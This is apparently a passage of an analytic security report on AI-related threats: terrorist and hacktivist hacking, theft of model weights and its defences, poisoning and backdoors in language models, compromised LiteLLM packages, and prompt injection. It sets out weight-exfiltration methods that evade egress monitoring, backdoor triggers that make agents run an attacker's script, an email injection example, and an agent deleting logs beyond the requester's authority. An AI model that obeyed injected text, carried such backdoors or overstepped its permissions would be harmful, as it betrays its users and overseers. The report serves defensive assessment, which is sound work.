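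The tools are also free or cheap. CSIS counted 368,944 text-generation models that anyone could download from the model-sharing site Hugging Face on 26 May 2026. Most are presumably useless for hacking, but an attacker who runs an open-weight model on their own machine has no provider monitoring them. Monitoring matters because terrorists do get caught through what they do online. According to Europol, internet searches about explosives led to the detection in September 2025 of two young men in Belgium who were planning an attack.

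Attackers can also pay for what they can't do themselves. Alexe notes that criminals sell ready-made malware and DDoS attacks, and the Lumma Stealer case showed that they also sell stolen passwords. Europol warns that terrorists could buy such services, though it found no sign that structural ties between terrorists and criminal networks were widespread.

Evidence supports each part of this argument, but nobody has publicly shown a terrorist group combining them. The people who ran the known AI campaigns could assemble the software, choose suitable targets and recognise when the model was wrong. The case of the lone hacker in Zhuhai suggests that such campaigns no longer require a state, though they may still require someone with hacking expertise.

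On balance, terrorist groups' lack of skill is becoming a poor reason for reassurance, but they still prefer simple, visible violence. Over the next year or two, they will most likely flood more websites with traffic, steal more personal data and tamper with some badly protected equipment. A terrorist group acting alone remains unlikely to cause a blackout, but that judgement is based more on what such groups want than on what they could learn to do.

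### Hacktivists with a state behind them

Hacktivists, who attack computers for a political cause, can be hard to class as either terrorists or state attackers because some of them have government help. In December 2025 US agencies and their foreign partners issued a joint advisory about four pro-Russia groups. It linked Cyber Army of Russia Reborn to Russia's military intelligence service, and NoName057(16) to a centre, set up on the Kremlin's behalf, that monitors young people's activity online. The other two groups were Z-Pentest and Sector16. The groups targeted water, food and energy companies, looking for industrial equipment whose remote-access connections were open to the internet and had weak passwords or none.

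The agencies considered these groups less skilled than state hackers and prone to exaggerating their successes, but said some attacks had caused physical damage. The same month, the US Justice Department alleged that Cyber Army of Russia Reborn had spilled hundreds of thousands of gallons of drinking water and caused an ammonia leak at a Los Angeles meat plant. This is the most useful evidence available on what a terrorist group could do, because it shows that publicity seekers with modest skills have already damaged equipment that essential services rely on. A jihadist group could look for the same open connections.

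Most hacktivist attacks do much less. CTAC, whose yearly report appears on the website of Lithuania's national cyber security centre, counted 5,418 incidents in 2025, of which 44.4 percent were DDoS attacks. Politically motivated groups caused much of this disruption, mainly for visibility and psychological effect.

According to Alexe, pro-Iranian hacktivists launched 149 DDoS attacks on 110 organisations in 16 countries after the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. On 4 March the Cyber Jihad Movement, which supports al-Qaeda, announced that it would join them, although al-Qaeda is Sunni and Iran's government is Shia. Alexe argues that al-Qaeda's supporters could gain tools and access by joining, and could hide among the other attackers. This is plausible, but the evidence for it is a communiqué, and Alexe describes no joint attack.

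Help could also go the other way, from a state to people willing to commit violence. In an interview that WaterISAC's *CTC Sentinel* (2026) summarises for water utilities, a former FBI official said one of their greatest concerns was that a state such as Iran or Russia could steer a terrorist or an extremist who might not know whom they were serving. Europol reports that hostile actors already use proxies this way for terrorist offences in Europe, and that countries don't classify all of the resulting crimes as terrorism.

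### When a state body is on the terrorist list

Some governments label parts of other states as "terrorist". In 2019 the United States designated Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of the armed forces with its own hackers, as a foreign terrorist organisation. Iran responded by giving the same label to the US military command for the Middle East. The EU added the Guards to its terrorist list on 19 February 2026, according to Europol.

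US agencies attributed the attacks on controllers in American water systems to hackers affiliated with the Guards, so by the American or European list, a terrorist organisation has already attacked critical infrastructure. For planning, though, the Guards are a state attacker, with a state's money, staff and protection from arrest. Grouping them with the Cyber Jihad Movement would make jihadists look far more capable than they are.

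The terrorist label has legal consequences that a defender should know before an incident. Supporting a listed organisation is generally a crime, so a company that pays a ransom may be breaking the law if the hackers turn out to work for the Guards. Its lawyers need time to check this, which is another reason to be able to restore systems without paying.

### Planning for a threat of this size

RAND used a well-resourced terrorist organisation as an example of OC3, but no publicly known jihadist attack on computer systems looks stronger than OC2. A hospital or water company that can keep out ordinary criminals is therefore reasonably protected against these groups, and has little reason to buy products sold specifically against "cyberterrorism". Its most urgent jobs are to take equipment off the open internet, put strong logins on whatever must stay reachable, and have a provider filter denial-of-service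 traffic.

The Ferizi case shows why any organisation that holds the home addresses of soldiers, police officers or officials, even a shop, should protect that data as if its release could get someone hurt. It should also decide in advance how it would warn those people if the data leaked.

Terrorists' aims make some precautions more important than they are against a state or a gang. A terrorist group has little reason to gain access to a system and wait, as a state might. Because it wants to cause fear, it can gain almost as much from falsely claiming an outage as from causing one. An operator can refute such a claim the same day if its own records show that the pumps never stopped. Operators also should not treat a claim of responsibility as proof of who attacked, or assume that an attacker using a jihadist name has only a jihadist group's abilities. The attack on TV5Monde was claimed in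 a jihadist name but later linked to Russian hackers.

The assessment needs review every few months. Raising it would be justified if a terrorist group were shown to have carried out an intrusion with AI agents, or to have bought access to a utility's network or received it from a state. AI companies that claim to protect their models against terrorist organisations face the same uncertainty, because no terrorist group is publicly known to have tried to steal a leading model's weights.

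## Keeping model weights and research secrets from being stolen

In mid-2026 Anthropic had two models with identical weights, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. It gave Mythos 5 only to invited organisations because of the model's hacking ability. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's account of the company's own assessment, Fable 5 went on general release behind a broader set of classifiers, which are separate programs that block dangerous requests. The classifiers are not part of the weights, so anyone who stole Fable 5's weights would have had Mythos 5 too.

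The theft of model weights is permanent, because a company can't recall a copied file the way it can cancel a stolen password. The thief could use the copy in private to look for software flaws, train it further for military work, or study it to find inputs that fool the original. Running the model takes suitable chips, which a major state has but a smaller group would have to rent.

### How a thief could reach the weights

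RAND's 2024 report lists 38 ways to steal a model's weights. Many are ordinary hacking, in which an intruder exploits a flaw in a server, steals a password or breaks the login system itself. Some bypass the main defences, for instance by finding a copy left on a less secure machine. Others work through people, by bribing or blackmailing an employee or getting an agent hired, or through suppliers, such as a cloud provider or the author of a software library. Physical methods include plugging a device into a server, picking up the radio signals it gives off and, at the extreme, a military takeover. A few methods are specific to AI, such as tricking the model into running code, or asking it enough questions to train an imitation on the answers.

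Most safeguards close only some of these routes. Disk encryption protects the weights if someone steals a hard drive, but it does little against an engineer whose job is to load the model. A developer also cannot keep the weights offline, because the chips use them to produce every word of an answer, often in several data centres at once. RAND advised keeping all copies on a few closely monitored systems and reducing the number of people who can access them.

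### Ten controls, and whom they are meant to stop

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) lists ten controls that protect its model weights, some of which make it harder to break in. Employees' computers run only software approved in advance, so a malicious attachment like the one that let attackers into the HSE should not run. Staff log in with hardware keys, which don't work on a fake login page. Only devices that Anthropic manages can log in to systems containing weights, so a password stolen from a home computer is not enough to get in.

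Other controls limit what intruders can do once they get in. A second employee has to approve any request to reach the weights. Users of privileged cloud accounts must log in again every hour, which limits how long a stolen session is useful. Sensitive systems reject commands from outside approved network locations, even when the credentials are valid. Network segmentation keeps an intruder in a less sensitive system from reaching a more sensitive one.

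The remaining controls deal with copying. Cloud rules prevent anyone from writing weights to storage outside the company's perimeter, and a limit on outgoing data makes a large transfer slower and easier to spot. Central monitoring collects logs from across the company and flags unusual patterns, which can help at any stage if someone acts on the alert.

These measures are sensible, but a strong attacker can get around many of them. Volt Typhoon's intruders used administration tools already on the machines, which a list of approved software would allow. An attacker with a zero-day for the server running the approval system can bypass the requirement for a second approval.

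Anthropic says its controls are meant to stop criminals, hacktivists, corporate spies and unsophisticated insiders. It puts three groups out of scope: state programmes that specifically target the company, about ten non-state groups with state-level resources, and "sophisticated insiders". The last group includes anyone, whatever their skill, who has standing access to systems that process weights or can request it for a limited time. A junior engineer with such access therefore counts as sophisticated, as would a North Korean agent who had got that engineer's job. RAND's SL3 is supposed to stop insiders as well as crime syndicates, so Anthropic's stated aim falls short of SL3 on this point.

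According to ai.rud.is, the August edition of the report kept the same ten controls and exclusions, and added that no leading developer could currently stop such attackers. It also redacted caveats on six of the ten controls without identifying which six. There are good reasons to hide the gaps from attackers, but the redactions leave outsiders with only a list from the company that runs the controls and no way to judge whether they would work.

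Other developers' commitments are hard to compare. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, in its 2025 versions, recommends roughly SL2 security for models that could give substantial help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, rising to SL4 for models that could automate AI research. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 requires stronger security for its more dangerous models, but describes the controls by type rather than by RAND level. xAI said in 2025 that it aimed to prevent theft by "a motivated non-state actor", which is close to Anthropic's scope. Most of these commitments are voluntary, though California now requires large developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights.

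Anthropic's policy recommends more for the industry than the company promises for itself. According to thezvi's critical commentary *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the policy recommends that every leading developer protect against insiders up to and including the chief executive, and it names SL4. thezvi found it ambiguous how hard Anthropic would try to meet that standard if its competitors didn't.

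The most recent evidence of companies' security levels is a Financial Times story of 4 December 2026. According to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*, the story cited two unnamed people who put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, and Reuters could not verify it. The claim is weakly supported but believable, since it matches Anthropic's stated scope. If it is right, and so is Thiergart's May 2025 guess that most leading developers were between SL2 and SL3, these two companies have risen by at most one level in a year and a half.

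### How long a theft takes

The limit on outgoing data still works after the other controls have failed. It relies on the weights being large, because the time a theft takes is the size of the file divided by the rate at which the thief can send it. If the weights take up two terabytes and an intruder can send one megabyte a second unnoticed, the transfer takes two million seconds, or about 23 days. Compressing the file sixteenfold first would cut that to about a day and a half.

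Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, tested whether two small open-weight models could be compressed that far without ruining them. Engineers already compress models to make them cheaper to run, usually by a factor of up to four, but the compressed model has to stay fast. A thief can accept a file that is unusable until it is repaired later.

The method splits the weights into short groups and replaces each group with the closest match from a small catalogue, so the file only needs to store catalogue numbers. It then does the same with the remaining error, up to four times. After the theft, the thief rebuilds approximate weights and trains the model briefly to restore its abilities. For the smaller model, this took about 0.01 percent as much text as the original training.

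The table shows the measured results and the effect of each compression factor on the two-terabyte example. The scores come from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing earns about 25 percent. An uncompressed model stores 16 bits per weight.

| Model | Bits left per weight | File shrinks by a factor of | MMLU score, before and after | Time to send two terabytes' worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
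| Uncompressed | 16 | 1 | no change | 23 days |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 2.03 | 8 | 56.5, 55.5 | 2.9 days |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 1.15 | 14 | 56.5, 54.9 | 1.7 days |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.58 | 28 | 56.5, 48.4 | 20 hours |
| Qwen2-7B | 3.01 | 5 | 70.5, 65.5 | 4.4 days |
| Qwen2-7B | 2.26 | 7 | 70.5, 61.2 | 3.3 days |
| Qwen2-7B | 1.52 | 11 | 70.5, 48.5 | 2.2 days |

Brown and colleagues' headline figure of sixteenfold compression is thus nearer fourteenfold, and it holds only for the smaller model. The larger one lost 22 points at a factor of eleven, but it also got only a twentieth as much repair training, so the results don't show whether its size or the shorter training caused the loss. The paper suggests that a factor of 160 may be possible for a 70-billion-parameter model, because the compressed weights stayed numerically close to the originals, but nobody ran the full tests to see whether that model still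 worked. A state that had stolen a leading model could do far more repair training than a few academics, though, so the weaker results shouldn't reassure defenders much.

The paper also models a more difficult theft, in which the intruder controls a server that answers the public and the defender inspects everything that leaves it. The intruder therefore opens fake customer accounts and hides pieces of the weights inside normal-looking answers. The estimate assumes a model about the size of GPT-4, up to 200,000 fake accounts, and hidden data in a tenth of the output. With text answers alone, the theft would take an estimated 6,000 days for the uncompressed model and 188 days after compression by a factor of 32. If each account also receives one picture a day, the times fall to 118 days and less than four days. Pictures shorten the theft even more than compression does, so moving image generation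 away from the machines that hold the language model's weights would be a useful precaution.

The model uses a 0.1 percent daily chance of detection, however much data the thief sends. This assumption is a weak point, and it makes even the 118-day uncompressed theft likely to succeed. With a 5 percent daily chance, the uncompressed theft would almost certainly fail under the same formula, while the four-day compressed theft would still succeed about four times in five. Monitoring that would catch a slow leak within a month or two is therefore inadequate if a thief can finish in four days.

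A strict limit on outgoing data is also hard to apply to a popular product. For the theft of a two-terabyte model to take a year, even after fourteenfold compression, the limit would have to be about 4.6 kilobytes, or several hundred words, per second. That might suit a small research team. But a service with 100 million daily users who each receive about ten pages of text would send out three terabytes of legitimate traffic a day, which is more than the size of the model.

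### Making the weights themselves harder to steal

Brown and colleagues tested three defences that alter the weights. One trains the model so that its weights resemble each other less and therefore compress badly. It made compression only 3 to 10 percent harder, which would add a few hours to a theft lasting a day or two.

Another defence keeps rearranging the weights without changing the model's answers, so that fragments stolen at different times don't fit together. A standard linear algebra technique can get around this by putting the fragments back into a common form. In a test on one layer, a short round of training then made the layer usable again. Rebuilding a whole model this way was much harder, so the defence may still delay attackers.

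The third is a forensic watermark, a hidden code in the weights that records which server a copy came from and when. Adding it to a layer took a tenth of a second, and it survived further training intact. The paper calls it the most promising of the three because it is quick to add and works, but didn't test it against someone trying to remove it. It also helps only after a theft. When a model from the French company Mistral appeared online in January 2024, its chief executive said that an employee of an early customer had leaked a compressed, watermarked copy. The watermark could help trace the leak, but the file stayed on the internet.

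### A standard for stopping the strongest states

In 2024, RAND thought SL5 was out of reach. An industry group called the SL5 Task Force wants AI developers to be ready by 2028 or 2029 to implement it within six months of deciding to. The group published its first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), in March. The draft adds 43 controls, in ten families, to NIST's general catalogue of security controls. It covers only measures that take years to arrange, such as special buildings and new chips, so a company that met all 43 would still need many other measures to reach SL5.

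The draft puts the whole research operation on a network with no outside connection. The most valuable models are kept in "weight enclaves", smaller isolated zones inside that network, each within a single site. Hardware limits how fast data can leave an enclave, and the limit has to be low enough to make copying the weights impractical even if nobody notices the attempt. Staff carry larger transfers out by hand on encrypted disks.

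The building rules come from American standards for rooms that hold top-secret intelligence. The walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier without windows, except where safety codes require them. People enter through a pair of interlocking doors that stop anyone from following a colleague in. Phones and other wireless devices must stay outside. The racks that run the protected models need shielding that weakens escaping radio signals by a factor of ten billion, because a spy can sometimes reconstruct data from those signals.

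Nobody may be alone in these rooms. The draft sorts jobs into five sensitivity levels, and only people at the top level can enter without an escort. They fill in a long disclosure form modelled on the one for US security clearances, sit for interviews, and repeat the checks every 13 months. They also accept close monitoring and restrictions on what they do after they leave the job.

The hardware requirements may be the hardest to meet on time. Encryption normally protects data on a disk or in a cable, but a computer has to decrypt the weights to use them, and anyone who controls the computer can then read them. The draft calls for AI chips that decrypt the weights internally and keep the result hidden from the rest of the computer. Such a chip would run only code with an approved digital signature, encrypt its traffic with neighbouring chips, and resist physical tampering. It would also have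 to stop attackers from combining permitted operations to leak data, and current products can't prevent this.

Nvidia's Blackwell chips have some of these features, but they rely partly on the main processor beside them, and Nvidia's security guarantees don't cover physical attacks. In October 2025, American researchers showed that equipment costing less than $1,000, attached to a server's memory, could extract keys that this kind of protection depends on. Chip designers fix security features years before a product ships, so developers who want better chips in 2028 need to be negotiating for them now. The draft lists as an open question whether suitable chips will be available in time.

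The paper acknowledges other gaps too. A company's own security chief would certify its buildings, which may not mean much. A private employer may not be able to vet people well enough, and encryption may not protect a long-distance link against a top state, even with two devices from different makers in a row.

### What it would do to research

The SL5 draft prohibits interactive coding inside an enclave. Each new piece of code must be tested and signed before it can access the weights, which would slow research that relies on trial and error. For example, a researcher who wants to find out which parts of a model are active when it gives a false answer would normally open an interactive session, try something, look at the result and try again, perhaps fifty times in an afternoon. Under the draft's rules, those fifty attempts could take weeks.

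Training would suffer as well. Developers increasingly want to spread one training run over several data centres, and those sites have to exchange enormous amounts of data. If the data has to travel by disk, such runs may become infeasible. Some kinds of training might manage with one exchange a day, though this is speculation.

The draft would limit the damage by keeping most research outside the enclaves. Work that doesn't need direct access to the weights could continue in the wider isolated network under looser rules, including experiments that AI models write and run. This could work well for a company that mainly wants its best model to do AI research internally, which is the case the draft is written for. It would be a poor fit for a company that earns its money by selling the same model to the public over the internet. A developer that adopted the standard would also have to accept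 slower work, and because the standard is voluntary, it couldn't stop competitors from carrying on as before.

### Secrets that fit in a notebook

Limits on outgoing data don't protect algorithmic insights, which may fit on a single page. The known thefts of this kind were not technically difficult. The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had broken into an online forum where OpenAI employees discussed their work, and had stolen details about the design of the company's technology. The hacker, who broke in in early 2023, apparently got these details without reaching the systems where the company builds its models.

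Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres. Ding pasted their contents into a note-taking app on a work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. A US jury convicted Ding of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026. Approved-software lists and hardware keys would have made little difference, because the app was part of the laptop's ordinary software and Ding was an authorised user.

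Insights therefore need different safeguards from weights, which is another reason to rate the two separately, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues do. The useful safeguards for insights mostly concern people: telling each researcher only what the job requires, logging who opens which documents, and keeping sensitive discussion out of company-wide channels. These measures cost little compared with a windowless data centre, but they are unpopular because researchers get ideas from hearing about colleagues' work, and a team that doesn't know about a failed experiment may repeat it.

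Even strict secrecy protects research insights less well than weights, because an engineer can remember that a certain method worked but can't memorise two terabytes. People change employers, often legally, and take that knowledge with them. A developer can probably delay the spread of an insight by months, which may be worth paying for in a field where methods improve so quickly, but is unlikely to keep it from a determined state for years.

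### Using or copying a model without the file

Attackers may not need to steal a model's weights to use it. In April 2026, contractors at data-labelling companies that worked for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform and obtained an API key, a code that lets software use a model. ai.rud.is reports that the key gave them access to Mythos Preview, a restricted model with strong hacking abilities, for roughly two weeks. Anthropic ended the access within 90 minutes of learning about it and said that nobody had reached weights or customer data. *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic's Mythos AI* (Jungco, 2026) probably describes the same incident. It reports that a handful of users got in through a contractor-linked system just after the model's limited release.

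Anthropic's 90-minute response was good, but the two-week delay points to weaker detection. The ten controls protect the weights, and as far as is known they did so here. Access came through a supplier's platform, where Anthropic had less control over who was using it. Outside vendors, not Anthropic, had vetted the roughly 50,000 people with access through its human feedback platforms, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. If the contractors had copied the weights, Anthropic could not have stopped them from using the model by revoking their access.

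In distillation, a developer sends a strong model a very large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Companies legitimately use this standard technique to make small versions of their own products, but using it on a competitor's model through fake accounts is disputed. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using more than 24,000 fake accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to Just Security. In September, Anthropic attributed 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, according to Qubit's *Anthropic* (2026).

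The US government has taken the companies' side. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said in April that such campaigns let foreign developers release models that seem to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In a joint warning on 8 September, the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA named six Chinese companies and said that the campaigns dated back to at least late 2024 and that the Chinese government was probably aware of them, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. China's embassy in Washington had denied earlier accusations and said that Beijing valued intellectual property, TechRadar reported. Outsiders can't easily check the figures, because the account records belong to companies that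 compete with the accused.

Distillation usually produces a weaker model than the original, as Brown and colleagues note, and it doesn't give the attacker the weights. It is hard to stop because the attacker uses the model as a customer would. Anthropic's main defence is to hide the material most useful for training another model. It shows users a summary of the model's reasoning, and a smaller model paraphrases much of the text that Fable 5 writes between steps of a task. In Anthropic's tests, models trained on the altered transcripts improved clearly less at coding and hacking than models trained on the originals, but the results for biology were mixed. Anthropic called the defence "not yet highly robust" against someone trying to get around it.

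Tighter customer checks and better protection against distillation make it harder to obtain a model's abilities without stealing its weights. ai.rud.is points out that Anthropic, in its own report, expects this to make stealing the weights more attractive. A developer that improves these defences therefore also has to strengthen the security of its weights.

### Can anyone keep a model from a top state?

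No leading developer appears to have publicly confirmed that a state has stolen the weights of a closed model. The known leaks include the Mistral case and Meta's first LLaMA model, which someone with access posted online in March 2023 while the company was sharing it with approved researchers. In both cases, the maker found out because the leaker published the file, which a spy would not do.

In 2016 a CIA employee stole a large collection of the agency's hacking tools, possibly as much as 34 terabytes of data, or 17 times the size of a two-terabyte AI model. WikiLeaks began publishing the material the next year. A CIA task force concluded that if the employee had given it to a foreign state instead, the agency might still not have known about the theft.

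Sceptics about SL5, who include some of the experts RAND interviewed, can point to that theft and to others. Weights look particularly hard to protect, because thousands of chips use them all day, and even small secrets in daily use can be stolen. In 2023 Chinese hackers read US officials' email using a stolen Microsoft signing key, and a government review the following year found that Microsoft still didn't know how they had obtained it.

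The CIA theft is weak evidence against SL5, however, because the unit involved had neglected ordinary safeguards. The task force found that staff had shared administrator passwords and that the unit had no effective controls on removable disks. The SL5 draft leaves such safeguards to the existing high-security standards that it builds on. Its speed limit on outgoing data is also a stronger protection than anything the agency had, since it doesn't depend on spotting the thief. The limit's weak point is the exception for disks that staff carry by hand. A state that had recruited both of the people who must be present could have them carry the weights out.

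Government help would therefore matter most in vetting. A private employer can check a candidate's criminal record and call former colleagues, but it can't ask an intelligence service whether a foreign agency has contacted the candidate's relatives. According to the draft, developers may need classified contracts or new legal powers to get that information. Governments could also supply stronger encryption equipment than companies can normally buy.

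With that help, SL5 looks plausible for a model that a small, well-vetted staff uses on one isolated site, but much less so for a model on sale to the public, with copies in many commercial data centres and terabytes of answers leaving every day. The leading developers currently make most of their money from public sales, and an assessor should assume that a state willing to spend years and a lot of money could obtain the weights of any model they sell.

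## Keeping AI software from being tampered with or hijacked

An attacker who can't steal a model's weights may still be able to change what the model does. Attackers can interfere long before anyone uses the model. A developer trains it on text from the public web, much of which strangers can edit. Other companies then connect it to free software packages written by people they don't know. Once in use, the system reads emails, web pages and documents that anyone could have written. Many AI systems are now agents, which can also act on what they read, for instance by running commands or sending messages.

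### Poisoned training data

Data poisoning means planting material in training data so that the finished model misbehaves as the attacker wants. A backdoor is the hardest kind to notice. The model behaves normally until its input contains a trigger, such as an odd phrase, and then does what the attacker chose. Ordinary testing will probably miss it because the testers don't know the trigger.

Researchers used to measure poisoning as a percentage of the training data, which was reassuring because even 0.1 percent of a large model's training text is a huge amount for an outsider to plant. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether an attack's success depends on that percentage. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at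 random through the training text. Each document contained ordinary prose, then a trigger, then gibberish. A successful backdoor would make the model produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared in its input.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the largest models' training data. The team found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the later and much smaller round of training that adapts a finished model. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the number of poisoned ones the attack needed.

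One person could publish 250 web pages in a few weeks. But producing gibberish is a simple behaviour for a model to learn, and it is more of a nuisance than a weapon. A 13-billion-weight model was also already small in 2025, and the team tested its models before the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a related experiment, the trigger made a model switch from English to German, and more training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

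A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tried something closer to a real attack. They poisoned 0.1 percent of the training text for three small models, then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that run commands on a computer. The hidden behaviour was to download and run a script from the attacker's server. One trigger was a folder path containing the word "anthropic". Such a path could easily occur on that company's machines, so the attacker would not need to do anything more once the agent was in use.

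The backdoor survived, and when the trigger was present, the largest model, with 4 billion weights, issued the malicious command at least once in 32 tries for 92.7 percent of the test requests, compared with 51.9 percent for the middle model and 13.1 percent for the smallest. Without the trigger, the models almost never issued the command, and they did about as well on standard tests as unpoisoned models.

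The 92.7 percent figure needs careful interpretation because the poison came to about 100 million tokens, roughly 240 times as much text as in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. When Hu and colleagues cut it to half a million tokens, close to the amount in those documents, the largest model still issued the command some of the time. The figure also counts one success in 32 tries as a successful attack, which favours the attacker, though a popular agent might encounter the trigger thousands of times. The rise with model size is worrying, but three small models are weak evidence that it would continue in larger ones.

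Developers' main defence is to filter the data before training. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that filtering by quality can remove most poisoned examples. That may not be enough if the attacker needs only a fixed number of them, since someone who plants 2,500 documents and loses 90 percent still has 250. The more effective poison in the 2026 experiment also read like ordinary technical writing, such as a changelog or a forum answer, which makes it hard for a filter to detect. Repairing a model afterwards is even harder, and according to *Be Kind, Rewrite* (2026), which proposes rewriting training examples as a defence, nobody yet knows how to reliably remove a backdoor that a deployed model has learned in fine-tuning.

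No state is publicly known to have planted such a backdoor in a leading commercial model. The nearest known activity is a cruder effort by a pro-Russian network called Pravda, which published millions of articles that few people read, apparently to get its claims into chatbots' answers. In 2025 the monitoring company NewsGuard found that leading chatbots repeated those claims about a third of the time, though some of that repetition probably came from live web searches rather than training.

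### Compromised packages and models

Poisoning is slow and may not work. Tampering with the software around a model is quicker, and criminals already do it. LiteLLM, a free package that lets a program use many companies' models through one connection, suffered two supply-chain attacks in 2026. It is an attractive target because it handles users' keys to those models.

In March 2026, attackers used a stolen access token to publish malicious versions of LiteLLM on the Python Package Index (PyPI), the public library of Python software. These versions, which collected passwords and keys, were downloaded more than 119,000 times in the two and a half hours before PyPI staff blocked them, according to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026). In August, the security company Hudson Rock linked an archive of the stolen data to 2,488 corporate domains, including those of Samsung and Cisco (Help Net Security,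 *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year*, 2026).

LiteLLM then rebuilt its release process. According to IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM*, the company began signing its software images and restricted publishing to an account tied to one office laptop. But LiteLLM (2026) reported that on 21 October its own release system "built, signed and published" another malicious version.

The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026) summarises the company's analysis of the cause. In May, someone put a file containing a master key in a public code repository. The team noticed and flagged the exposed keys for cancellation, but nobody cancelled that one. On 10 October the attacker used it to take over the repository owner's access, and from there obtained two engineers' tokens. Earlier in the week of the release, LiteLLM had relaxed the laptop rule to ship bug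 fixes daily, letting any two engineers start and approve a release. The attacker started the release with one stolen token and approved it with another.

The signature worked as designed, correctly showing that the file came from LiteLLM's release system. The two-person rule failed because it checked for two tokens, and one attacker held both.

The October version was on PyPI for less than two hours but had about 49,000 downloads, many of them probably by automated systems. Its malicious code ran whenever Python started, even if nobody used LiteLLM, and searched for cloud passwords and the login files of AI coding tools.

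A user could have avoided both attacks with two settings that PyPI recommends. With a lock file, the installer accepts only a version the user has already chosen and checks it against its hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the file's contents. PyPI estimates that 40 to 50 percent of LiteLLM installations in March had no such restriction and fetched the newest version. A "cooldown" makes the installer ignore anything published recently, for example in the last three days. It also delays urgent repairs, so it needs an exception for security updates.

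A cooldown works only if somebody else finds the malware before it ends. Criminals who steal every password they can find get caught within hours, but a state could be more careful. A programmer using the name Jia Tan spent about two years earning the trust of a small project called xz, a widely used Linux component, and hid a backdoor in it in 2024. A Microsoft engineer discovered the backdoor about five weeks later, more or less by luck, so a three-day cooldown wouldn't have helped. Many researchers suspect a state was responsible, though no government has publicly named one.

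Most recent "AI supply-chain attacks" have been attacks on ordinary software, according to Kate, a technical director at Britain's NCSC who gives only a first name, in an interview with Powell for the computing society BCS. But a company that downloads an open-weight model also faces the risk that the model itself contains a backdoor. Comparing the file's hash with the one the developer published would reveal a change made in transit. Neither that comparison nor rerunning the developer's tests would reveal a backdoor that was in the model before the developer calculated the hash.

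### Instructions hidden in ordinary text

In a prompt injection attack, the attacker hides instructions in text that the AI system will read, which requires no access to the training data or the software. For example, an email sent to someone whose assistant summarises incoming messages could tell the assistant to find the latest password reset and forward it to an outside address. If the assistant complies, the attacker has used its access without breaking into anything. In June 2025 researchers disclosed a flaw of this kind in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let a single email make the assistant leak internal data without the victim clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed it and said no customers had been affected.

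Programmers solved a similar problem in databases long ago. Attackers used to type database commands into web forms, and the database would run them. Programmers fixed this by sending the command and the user's text separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. Language models have no such separation, because the developer's rules, the user's request and the contents of a web page all reach the model as one sequence of tokens. Developers can mark where each part begins and train the model to give the web page less authority, but this training creates only a tendency, which a cleverly worded page can override. Kate told Powell that the weakness is difficult to eliminate because it stems from how language models work.

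Training and filters reduce the success rate of injection attacks. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it published results from a test by the security company Gray Swan. A single injection attempt against the model succeeded about 5 percent of the time, but attackers succeeded in about a third of cases when given ten attempts and in roughly 60 percent when given 100. The other leading models in the test did worse. Newer models have since replaced all of them, so the exact rates are out of date. An assessor should still ask how many attempts a quoted rate is based on, because an attacker can send 100 emails at almost no cost.

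Published defences also tend to be weaker than their reported results suggest. In October 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere tested 12 defences against prompt injection and related tricks, adapting their attacks to each one. They got past most of the defences more than 90 percent of the time, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

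The two kinds of attack can also be combined. In a second test of their poisoned agents, Hu and colleagues placed a rare string of punctuation in a ticket, chat message or log that the agent would read. The largest model issued the malicious command at least once in 32 tries for 10.5 percent of requests. This is far below the 92.7 percent for the folder path, but the string contained no instruction that a filter could recognise.

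### Limiting what a hijacked agent can do

If some injections will always succeed, the damage depends on what the agent has permission to do. Ordinary software outside the model has to enforce those permissions, because an instruction such as "never delete records" is just more text, which an injection may override. If the agent's account lacks the right to delete records, the command will fail even when an injection has led the model to issue it.

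The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) is the main government guidance on keeping AI software from being tampered with or hijacked. Agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand co-wrote it, and CISA (2026) announced it on 1 May. The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad access. One of their examples is an agent that installs security updates and can write to every file on the company's devices. Someone asks it to install a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it to, even though the person asking has no authority over them.

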